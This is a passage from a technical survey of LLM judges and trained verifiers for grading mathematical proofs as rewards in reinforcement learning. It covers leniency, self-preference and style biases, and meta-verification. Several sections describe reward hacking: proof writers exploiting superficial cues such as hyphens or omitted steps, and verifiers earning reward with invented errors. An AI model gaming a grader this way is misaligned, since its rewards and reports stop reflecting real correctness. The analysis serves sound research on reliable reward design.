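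Adding the reference solution to the scheme increased the error for every model except o3. Only GPT-4o's increase, 0.37 points, is clearly too large to be chance. However, Qu and colleagues saw the same effect with the judge they used in training, and left the reference solution out of its prompt.

Much of the benefit comes from grading bad proofs more accurately. Without a scheme or a reference solution, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem 7 points and described it as essentially correct. With both in the prompt, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

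Ma and colleagues then tried more elaborate procedures. Having the judge list errors and give a verdict of right or wrong before choosing a score helped o4-mini but made o3 worse. Having the judge criticise its own assessment and then grade again achieved little. Simply repeating the grading worked better. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with the scheme and the reference solution and takes the median score. Its mean absolute error is 0.926 points, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run, and 78% of its scores are within a point of the experts'.

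That figure probably makes ProofGrader look slightly more accurate than it is. ProofGrader used the same schemes as the experts, who could also look at a model's assessment before settling on a score. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its single-run error rose from 0.96 points to 1.16 with Gemini's schemes and 1.20 with its own. The average error also depends on which proofs the judge grades. On proofs by two much smaller models, ProofGrader's error was only 0.43 points, because about 70% of those proofs deserved no points and were easy to recognise as such.

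ProofGrader still overrated 10.8% of the proofs by more than a point and underrated 12.2%. It tended to overrate proofs whose layout mirrored the scheme, or that used impressive machinery without checking that it applied. It underrated some proofs that made a false start and then restarted correctly, though human graders had forgiven the false start. It also sometimes penalized one mistake twice, by withholding a checkpoint and then applying a deduction. The rule that only the largest deduction applies can't prevent this, because a lost checkpoint doesn't count as a deduction.

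### Picking the best of sixteen

A judge used as a reward has to rank attempts at the same problem. To test how well judges do this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each judge then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem.

| Who picks | Average expert score of the chosen proofs |
|---|---|
| Judge that only says correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
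| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The experts' own scores (human oracle) | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary judge and the best possible choice. It also beat methods in which o3 compared proofs in pairs, including a full tournament that needs 120 comparisons for 16 proofs.

Ma and colleagues attribute the binary judge's poor result to ties. If it marks six proofs correct, the scores don't show which is best, and if it marks all 16 incorrect, they don't show which came closest. Even the human oracle averaged only 4.62 points, so many of these problems had no full solution to pick. The result is good evidence for a graded scale when the goal is to pick one proof, but weaker evidence about training, where all 16 scores affect the update and an error in scoring the twelfth-best proof matters too. Ma and colleagues did not train a model with ProofGrader.

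### Instructions for the judge

Two judges with the same scheme can still differ in how strictly they apply it. Qu and colleagues compared five sets of instructions for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, using 438 human-graded proofs from MathArena. They measured accuracy in a way that suits GRPO. For each proof j of problem i, they took the score r and subtracted the average score for that problem:

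A(i, j) = r(i, j) − average of r over all proofs of problem i.

They then compared the judge's values of A with the human ones. A judge that gives every proof one point too many rightly has no error by this measure, because adding the same amount to every rollout's reward doesn't change which ones are above average.

A strict version of the instructions from Ma and colleagues had the lowest average error, at 1.21 points. The flexible version had an average error of 1.43, and the other three sets of instructions ranged from 1.36 to 1.57. The strict version keeps a rule that gives credit for equivalent steps in a different method, but adds one that automatically penalises any missing step of the scheme. The two rules would lead to opposite scores for Proof C.

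In one of the other sets, the judge must classify each problem it finds as either a critical error, which invalidates that line of reasoning, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. After a gap, the judge assumes the claim is true and continues checking, so it can still assess the rest of the proof.

The best grading instructions may vary by problem. In *Mixture of Graders*, a small model that picks a grading strategy for each problem reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

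MiniMax also instructs the judge to separate what is written in the proof from what the judge has inferred, which addresses a different fault. When grading Proof B, a capable model may fill in the missing fact that there are n odd numbers below 2n and award 7 points. The proof would then get credit for a step that only the judge took, much as a translator into Lean can repair the proof it is translating.

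MiniMax describes this rule for the judge that guides its search at test time. It reports that such rules brought some of the largest gains and are easy to overlook, but it gives no figures. Giving full marks to proofs that leave out hard steps would do more harm in training, because the proof writer would learn to leave out more of them.

### Proofs that the scheme did not foresee

Problem-specific schemes can reward a proof for resembling a known solution, a weakness that Ma and colleagues' experts confirmed. Model-written schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem about a bound, the model-written scheme divided the points among those steps, while the official scheme gave credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by whatever method.

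Flexible instructions are one remedy, but they work only if the judge reliably distinguishes valid alternatives from bad ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 did best with flexible instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with strict ones. Strict instructions are attractive for training because most runs need a judge that is cheap to run.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a judge treats valid proofs that take an unforeseen route. If one proof in fifty is of this kind, and the judge gives all of them 0 instead of 7, its average error increases by only 0.14 points. Strict instructions could therefore perform best in a test like the one Qu and colleagues ran, even if they made the judge fail every such proof.

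Mahdavi and colleagues try to make the scheme fit the proof. They collect many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum and then use a model in five steps:

1. Sort the solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break that group's solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Divide 7 points among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and score it.

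In one variant, the model rates how hard each main idea is to think of, from 1 to 5, and divides the points in proportion. Another gives credit for reaching the reference solution's intermediate results or equivalent ones. Mahdavi and colleagues report that their multi-step methods agree with human graders more closely than a single pass does. For the problem about divisors, someone on the forum has probably posted the induction proof, so Proof C would get a scheme that fits it, though a truly new proof still would not. The method also takes more computation than a single call, although a developer can store the results of most steps and reuse them.

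The more radical reply is to grade without a problem-specific scheme. Shao and colleagues do this for every proof, so their grading cannot favor an official solution path. But such schemes helped every model in Ma and colleagues' comparison, and Shao and colleagues had to train a special verifier to make up for not having them.

MiniMax grades each proof both with and without a scheme, and uses the lowest score from any judge as the final reward. The grade without a scheme can therefore lower the reward for a bad proof that happens to match the checkpoints, but it can't raise the reward for Proof C if another judge has given it 0. Using the highest score would fix this, but would also reward every invalid proof that even one judge wrongly scored highly. MiniMax tolerates more false rejects to reduce false accepts.

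## Measuring the judge's errors and biases

Whether MiniMax's trade is worthwhile depends on how often its judges make each kind of mistake. A developer can measure this before training by having the judge grade proofs that experts have already graded. Many such tests measure accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the experts'. Accuracy can be high even when most of the proofs the judge would reward are invalid.

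### Why accuracy misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of a proof writer's attempts at hard problems are valid, and that the judge accepts 10% of invalid proofs and rejects 20% of valid ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are valid, and the judge accepts 40 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 invalid ones, so 95 of the 135 accepted proofs, or about 70%, are wrong.

This judge is right about 89.5% of the proofs. A program that rejected everything unread would be right about 95%.

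| False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 89.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 90.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 20% | 98% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 95% | None accepted |

Eliminating all false rejects hardly changes the last column. Cutting false accepts from 10% to 1% changes it much more, but almost a fifth of the rewards would still go to invalid proofs. If half the attempts were valid, the judge in the first row would be less accurate, at 85%, but only 11% of the proofs it accepted would be invalid.

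In an NVIDIA study, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 grade 48 model-written proofs of two hard USAMO 2025 problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. GPT-5 was much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs. Showing GPT-5 a correct solution didn't fix the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five gradings.

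Accuracy can also make a cautious judge look worse than it is. The NVIDIA group tried a judge that splits each proof into steps and accepts the proof only if every step passes. On ProofBench's proofs, its accuracy was 85%, compared with 89% for the same model grading whole proofs. Only 11% of the proofs it accepted were wrong, compared with 26% for whole-proof grading, but it accepted just 36% of the valid proofs, down from 79%. The group concluded that grading by steps doesn't improve performance. That is fair for general use, but the choice is less obvious for training on problems where valid proofs are rare.

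One improvement is to report the two error rates separately, as *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) does when it compares open and proprietary judges on three human-graded collections. It also uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. A judge that rejects every proof scores only 50%. The judge in the first row above would score 85% however rare valid proofs were, so using this measure to assess the reward also requires an estimate of how many attempts are valid.

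### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level. Thirteen people, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selections, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect.

Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader independently makes a mistake with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

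(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. The independence assumption probably flatters the graders. Most disagreements arose because one person had overlooked an error, and when both overlook the same error they agree.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which they say were correct. The table gives the accuracy of some of these judges.

| Judge | One grading | Majority of five |
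|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do. Their results are much better than those Petrov and colleagues got from models grading solutions to USAMO 2025. Dekoninck's group attributes the difference to newer models, more problems, clearer instructions and an easier task, since giving a yes-or-no verdict is simpler than assigning a score.

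The claim holds for agreement on this collection. But with only 292 proofs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points or more, so the test can't reliably distinguish GPT-5 from Grok 4. The figures also count false accepts and false rejects together, and GPT-5's seven mistakes on USAMO problems came from a much harder set that contained no valid proofs.

The NVIDIA group found a more embarrassing weakness. They wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics:

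- If the problem contains the word "triangle", reject the proof.
- Otherwise, accept the proof if it contains three hyphens in a row, and reject it if it doesn't.

The rule judged about 65% of the test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

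Part of the rule's success may simply reflect the share of incorrect proofs. If 36% of the proofs are correct, rejecting them all would score 64%. The NVIDIA group lists a baseline of 53%, which doesn't fit that share, so the two papers seem to disagree about how many of the proofs are correct. Either way, a judge could do fairly well on this test by recognising who wrote a proof, and a model trained with such a judge could learn to use hyphens to earn a higher reward.

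### Averages and single grades

Luong and colleagues tested judges in two ways, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one test, ProofAutoGrader graded 840 solutions, one from each of 14 models for each problem in IMO-ProofBench. They compared each model's average grade from ProofAutoGrader with its average grade from experts. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, it was 0.87.

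The other test, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 human-graded solutions to the advanced problems. A judge must grade each one as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The most accurate judge, o3, got 54% right. The four grades are about equally common, so guessing would get about 25%.

The judges in the second test saw only the problem and the solution, while ProofAutoGrader also had a reference solution and grading guidelines. Averaging also explains much of the difference in results. Suppose a judge's grades are typically off by 2 points, in random directions. Over 30 problems, most of these errors cancel, and the average is off by only about 2/√30 ≈ 0.4 points. The experts' averages on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4 to 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so this judge would still rank the models quite well. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform generosity,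 so a judge that graded every proof one point higher than the experts did would still have a correlation of 1.

A correlation of 0.93 supports using ProofAutoGrader to compare models, which is what Luong and colleagues built it for. Training uses the grade of each attempt, so the 54% is closer to the relevant figure there, although a judge with a grading scheme should do better. The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's close agreement with the final scores on USAMO 2026, since that was also between averages.

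The choice of error measure can change which judge ranks higher. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won IMO gold gave the right grade to only 50% of the solutions, fewer than o3, but its average error was smaller (18.4% of the scale compared with o3's 20.2%) because its wrong grades were more often close to the right ones.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a search method for competition problems. It uses ProofAutoGrader for most of its scores, but experts regraded one full run for each of two Gemini models. The paper suggests treating any gap between the two sets of grades as a possible sign of reward hacking. This check is sensible even when an earlier test found a high correlation between the grader and experts.

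### Research-level proofs

*LemmaBench* (2026) measured the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, the quantity calculated in the base-rate example. Models tried to prove 240 lemmas from recent research, and a model judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on which model wrote them. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 67% to 83%, again depending on the model, so between a sixth and a third of the reviewed proofs were wrong.

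A judge can produce that result even with a low false accept rate. If it accepts 10% of the proofs and a quarter of those are wrong, it has wrongly accepted 2.5% of all proofs. Presumably at least 90% of the proofs were invalid, so a rough estimate of its false accept rate is under 3%. The sample is small, at 10 to 20 proofs per model, but reviewing only the accepted proofs is the right kind of check for a developer to copy, since it takes far less expert time than grading everything. It doesn't measure false rejects, however, and *LemmaBench* reports that its judge tends to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would ignore.

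### How Qu and colleagues chose a judge

Qu and colleagues compared candidate judges using the same measure they had used for the grading instructions, the error in the advantages (each grade minus the problem's average grade). An invented example shows why using this measure can reverse the ranking of two judges.

| | Grades of four proofs | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 4, −1, −2, −1 |
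| Judge A | 7, 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 4, −1, −2, −1 |
| Judge B | 6, 1, 7, 1 | 3.75 | 2.25, −2.75, 3.25, −2.75 |

Judge A's advantages are exactly right even though it misgrades every proof. Judge B misgrades only one, but that error throws its advantages off by an average of 2.6 points and causes training to encourage the worst of the four proofs most. The measure makes generous judges look slightly better than they are, because scores can't go above 7. If the first proof had deserved full marks, Judge A would have raised the other scores but not that one, narrowing the gap between them.

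Besides the 438 human-graded MathArena solutions, Qu and colleagues built a second test from 60 of their own training problems, using solutions by their 4-billion-parameter starting model and a 30-billion-parameter one. This test has no human grades, so they treated Gemini 3 Pro's grades as correct because they had found them consistent with human judgment. The table shows the average error in advantages for judges given the strict instructions. "Reasoning" refers to how long the judge thinks before grading.

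| Judge | Grading scheme | Scheme and reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The judge chosen was GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning. A model six times as large was only 0.03 points better, and a slow judge delays the whole training run. Judges from the Qwen3 family had already been ruled out because they couldn't reliably apply every part of a grading scheme.

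The choice is reasonable on these numbers, but they show only that the cheap judge is about as good as the expensive ones. An average error of 1.2 points is large on a 7-point scale. The tables also omit a judge that gives every proof the same grade, the counterpart of the program that rejects everything. Its advantages would all be 0, which is almost right on problems where nearly every attempt deserves 0 points.

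Using Gemini as the standard also hides errors that both models make, because these count as agreement. A human evaluator later reviewed a sample of QED-Nano's finished proofs and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most of them, but found its grading slightly generous at times. All the test proofs came from models that had not yet trained against this judge, so the test cannot measure how the judge's errors grow during training.

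### Better verdicts without better mathematics

The NVIDIA group built a test from 19 hard contest problems with integer answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, written by two models. The judge had to assess each solution without seeing the answer key. They balanced the solutions so that a judge that relied on the topic, the style or which model wrote the solution would do no better than chance.

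They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge, using GRPO and about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The model earned a reward when its verdict matched the human label. They tested it on the 19 problems and on about 200 proofs from 2025 olympiads. Each time, they took a majority vote over five gradings.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
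| Olympiad proofs | Accepted proofs that are valid (precision) | 23% | 54% |
| Olympiad proofs | Valid proofs that the judge accepts (recall) | 100% | 95% |
| Final-answer problems | Accepted solutions with the right answer | 60% | 63% |
| Final-answer problems | Right-answer solutions that the judge accepts | 67% | 17% |

The judge improved a lot on the olympiad proofs. On the final-answer problems, it became much stricter but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its precision there rose by about two points, which is within the noise. Half of the solutions to these problems had wrong answers, so the table implies that, after training, the judge's acceptance rate fell from about 67% to 17% for solutions with right answers and from about 44% to 10% for those with wrong answers.

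The NVIDIA group suspects that the judge learned to spot stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to set its threshold better, but did not get better at checking the mathematics. They conclude that current models often reward stylistic or procedural correctness over validity.

Another result supports the point about the threshold. Before any training, stricter instructions alone raised the same model's precision on the olympiad proofs to 58%, and it accepted 87% of valid proofs. Training on 3,000 human labels therefore had roughly the same effect as changing the prompt.

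The claim about style has weaker support, because the group never changed a proof's style while keeping its mathematics fixed. A right answer can also follow from a bad argument, so some of the new rejections were probably deserved. But 37% of the solutions the trained judge accepted still had wrong answers, and those acceptances were clearly errors. The result comes from one model and one fairly small training set, and the group expects harder proofs and longer training to help.

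### Leniency

Random errors do limited damage in training because they partly cancel over thousands of attempts, but a bias pushes the proof writer in the same direction every time. Taking a vote among several gradings by the same judge removes only the mistakes that the judge makes some of the time. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, admitting a solution to its training data only if several gradings agree unanimously, but this still can't catch an error that the judge makes every time.

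Leniency is the best-measured bias, and it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The NVIDIA group gave two judges three sets of instructions on the same olympiad proofs. The general set calls for a review of each step. The corpus set, from the Open Proof Corpus, has the judge accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The strict set requires a rigorous justification of every step and separates critical errors from justification gaps.

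| Judge | Instructions | Valid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B | Corpus | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | Strict | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 95% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Corpus | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strict | 45% | 94% |

With the strict instructions, GPT-OSS-120B rejected more than half of the valid proofs, but nearly everything it accepted was valid. With the general instructions, it accepted most of the valid proofs, but also many invalid ones. F1, a common summary that combines the last two columns into one figure, is still similar in the two cases, at 61% and 58%.

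A grading scheme can also make a judge less lenient, though not reliably. Adding the scheme raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 39% to 61% on ProofBench's proofs, but only from 23% to 24% on the olympiad proofs. The NVIDIA group concludes that schemes give no significant gain, which fits the olympiad result much better than the ProofBench result.

Some apparent leniency is a disagreement about standards. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests seven judges on university-level proofs, includes a set of criteria that lets a proof skip steps a specialist would find trivial. A judge that is accurate by these criteria could look lenient by a student's standard. A developer therefore has to decide how complete proofs should be before measuring whether the judge is too lenient.

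### Length and polish

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores on general tasks, but it didn't test proofs. None of these tests of proof judges measures length bias. A proper test would pad a proof with true but useless steps and see whether its grade changes. A correlation between length and grade wouldn't be enough, because a longer proof may deserve more points for filling in its steps, and extreme length can also be a sign of error. The NVIDIA group dropped every proof over about 10,000 tokens and noted that all of them were wrong.

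There is some evidence that polish, meaning confident and well-organised writing, can hide bad mathematics from a judge. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest grading disagreements, all of 4 points or more, and found that 80% involved a proof with a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. But there is no comparison group, and most proofs by modern models look polished. If 80% of the correctly graded proofs did too, the figure would not be evidence that polish misleads judges.

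*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the right design, varying the writing style of the answers its judges graded. But both judges, older open models, gave nearly perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers whatever the style, so there was no room for a difference between styles to appear. The results can't rule out style bias in judges of hard proofs.

A terse, elegant style can also make mistakes harder to detect, as the evaluator who reviewed proofs for Qu and colleagues found with another model, Nomos-1.

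### A model's own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge each other's proofs and their own. Each column of the table shows one judge's accuracy.

| Author of the proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 86.9% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.1% | **81.3%** | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 83.1% | **76.9%** | 79.1% |
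| Qwen3-235B | 80.6% | 84.1% | 87.8% | **84.4%** |

Three of the four judges were least accurate when grading their own proofs. Gemini, o4-mini and o3 were also each the least accurate of the four judges on the proofs they had written. For example, Gemini judged o3's proofs correctly 92% of the time, compared with 77% for o3 itself. This counts against the explanation that some models write proofs that are harder to judge.

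The individual figures are uncertain because 292 proofs by six models come to only about 50 per model. Lower accuracy on their own proofs also doesn't necessarily mean that judges favour them, since a judge could err by being too harsh. Dekoninck and colleagues interpret the result as a difficulty in recognising one's own mistakes, which is plausible because a model that believes a false lemma when writing a proof will probably believe it when grading one.

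A judge may also favour models from its own company, as when o4-mini graded OpenAI's proofs generously on USAMO 2025. Outside mathematics, *Play Favorites* found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers even after it adjusted for length, while Llama models sometimes underrated theirs. The bias therefore differs between models, so a developer has to test the particular judge on proofs from the model being trained. Qu and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this bias by using an OpenAI model to judge a Qwen model's proofs.

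### Attachment to the reference solution

A reference solution could help a judge find errors, or lead it to reject valid proofs that take another route. Dekoninck and colleagues measured the net effect on accuracy by adding the official solution to the prompt. The weakest of the eight judges, an 8-billion-parameter model, gained 4.7 percentage points, and Qwen3-235B gained 3.1. GPT-5 lost 0.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.7. Dekoninck and colleagues consider the gains too small to be significant. When Qu and colleagues tested three judges on their training problems, the reference solution made all three slightly worse.

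This pattern is consistent with a reference solution helping judges that can't solve the problem and distracting those that can. But neither test measures attachment to the reference separately, because both mix valid proofs that follow it, valid proofs that don't, and invalid proofs of every kind. With the reference, a judge could catch more errors but also reject more valid proofs that take a different approach, with no change in its accuracy.

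Luong and colleagues give examples of ProofAutoGrader penalizing correct but unconventional solutions, but don't say how often this happens. A developer could measure this by collecting valid proofs that use unusual methods, such as the induction argument in Proof C, and having the judge grade each one with and without the reference solution. None of these studies reports such a test.

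## Training a dedicated proof verifier

If a judge makes too many mistakes on a developer's own proofs, the developer can try stricter instructions or train a verifier, a model that specialises in finding errors in proofs and grading them. Training one requires proofs with trustworthy grades and a reward that the verifier can't earn without reading the proof. Shao and colleagues describe one such verifier in detail.

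### A reward for the right grade

The 17,503 problems in DeepSeekMath-V2 come from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The researchers favoured olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's general reasoning models wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper doesn't give the size of that sample.

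For each proof, the verifier writes an analysis that lists any errors it finds, then predicts a grade s′. If the expert's grade is s, the reward is

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response contains a set phrase and a grade in a box, and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response therefore earns:

| Expert's grade | Verifier predicts 0 | Verifier predicts 0.5 | Verifier predicts 1 |
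|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A prediction of 0.5 always earns at least half the reward, so it is the safe choice when the verifier is unsure. Suppose that, for a certain kind of proof, experts give a grade of 0 in 45% of cases, 0.5 in 10% and 1 in 45%. Predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, and predicting 0.5 earns 0.55. An extreme prediction earns the most on average only when that grade is more likely than not. This is sensible for predicting grades, but it means a proof that is probably either perfect or worthless can get half marks.

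### Right grades for invented reasons

This reward does not depend on the content of the analysis. On a flawed proof, a verifier can earn the full reward by predicting the right grade, even if the errors it reports are made up.

Proof B asserts that two of the chosen numbers share an odd part but never counts the odd parts. Suppose the expert gave it 0.5. One verifier points out the missing count and predicts 0.5. Another also predicts 0.5 but wrongly claims that the smaller number might not divide the larger. Both verifiers earn a reward of 1.

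A verifier that bases its grades on something other than a proof's errors, such as the topic or style, will misgrade proofs when the topic or style changes. This is a problem even if the proof writer receives only the grade. Anyone who uses the verifier's analysis to repair the proof will also repair the wrong thing.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject a bad proof without properly explaining what is wrong with it. Experts recorded the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and a model compared each judge's analysis with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave an adequate explanation for only 55% of them, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

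### Checking the criticism

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. It takes four steps:

1. Train a first verifier with the grade reward.
2. Have experts grade that verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Train another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades.
4. Train the verifier again, with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor in its reward.

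The new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_meta is 0 if every reported error is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if the errors are all real, the analysis describes them accurately and the grade follows from them. Since the reward is multiplied by R_meta, a correct grade now earns nothing if every reported error is unfounded. The final verifier trained on both tasks, so it can also check other analyses.

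On graded proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its score was also part of the reward. Some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. New expert grades of the analyses would have settled this, but Shao and colleagues report none.

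The meta-verifier's instructions have a gap of their own. They tell it to assess only the errors that an analysis reports. If the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier has to accept this, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. There is a reason for the rule, because confirming a reported error is easier than searching for one. But it leaves the grade reward as the only penalty for missing an error. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the rewards are:

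| What the verifier does | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real error, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real error and an invented one, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented errors, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no errors, predicts 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A verifier that misses a small error completely gets the same reward as one that finds it but also reports a false one. The leniency is mostly towards small flaws, because a verifier that misses every error in a proof that deserves 0 gets no reward. A verifier that finds only one of three errors but still predicts the right grade is not penalized. So the analyses could have reached 0.96 partly because the verifier stopped reporting errors it was unsure about.

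Kong and colleagues avoid this gap by showing their meta-verifier the experts' notes, so that it can penalise omissions. They compared two versions of a verifier on 94 held-out proofs. The version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and the version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. This is weak evidence that rewarding reasons also improves verdicts, because the difference amounts to fewer than five proofs.

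### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof writer's errors become subtler, the verifier needs new training examples. At first, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each new proof so that experts could concentrate on the errors it reported. Checking a reported error is exactly the meta-verifier's job, so they went on to automate that as well. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely:

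1. Generate n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, run m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of them agree with it.
3. Find the lowest grade that any analysis gave. If at least k analyses with that grade are confirmed, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed error, label the proof 1.
5. In all other cases, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

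The paper doesn't give the values of n, m and k. With n = 4, m = 3 and k = 2, the procedure would work like this on four invented proofs:

| Proof | Grades in the four analyses | Meta-verifications that agree | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| R | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2 of 3, 3 of 3 and 3 of 3 | None |
| S | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None needed | 1 |

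Proof P is labeled 0 because two confirmed analyses gave it that grade. The only complaint about Proof Q was unfounded. Proof R has only one confirmed analysis with a grade of 0, and the procedure requires two. Two confirmed analyses gave it 0.5, but the procedure doesn't fall back on that grade, so the proof is either sent to an expert or dropped from the training set.

Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement between these labels and experts' judgments, but they give no figures.

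### Errors that every analysis misses

Proof S may be valid, or it may contain an error that all four analyses missed. The procedure cannot distinguish these two cases because the meta-verifier has nothing to check.

If each analysis independently catches an error with probability q, all n miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the verifier catches a particular error 10% of the time, the meta-verifier confirms every catch, and there are no false alarms. With n = 16 and k = 2, the proof gets the correct label in 49% of cases, drops out or goes to an expert in 33%, and wrongly gets a score of 1 in 19%. With 64 analyses, the chance of a wrong label falls to about 0.1%.

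But extra analyses don't help if q is 0, and the wrong label also harms the next round of training. If a later version of the verifier spots the error and grades the proof 0, it gets a reward of 0 because the label is 1, so training teaches it to overlook the error again.

DeepSeek's setup probably makes such blind spots more common. In each round, the proof writer starts from the verifier's parameters, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs. An error about some theorem could easily end up in both, which would fit the Open Proof Corpus results, where most judges had trouble grading their own proofs.

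In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how often models are wrong when they agree. They had three models from different companies give five verdicts on each proof, and people then checked samples of the proofs on which all five agreed. In total, people confirmed about 91% of 358 unanimous acceptances and 79% of 299 unanimous rejections. In one set of Putnam proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all five verdicts accepted 19 proofs, and people found that 6 of them were wrong.

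These figures don't apply directly to DeepSeek, which used a different verifier and probably more analyses. Meta-verification would also have caught some of the mistaken rejections, but not the mistaken acceptances, which are more dangerous in a reward.

### ProofVerifier's mass-produced examples

Yang and colleagues needed those verdicts to make training data cheaply. Their system, which they first called Proof-RM, combines a source of problems, a method of writing proofs and a model that writes them. The problems come mainly from OlympiadBench (a collection of contest problems), USAMO and the Putnam, without geometry. The main methods are:

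- writing a proof from scratch,
- rewording a reference solution,
- hiding key steps of a reference solution and having a model fill them in.

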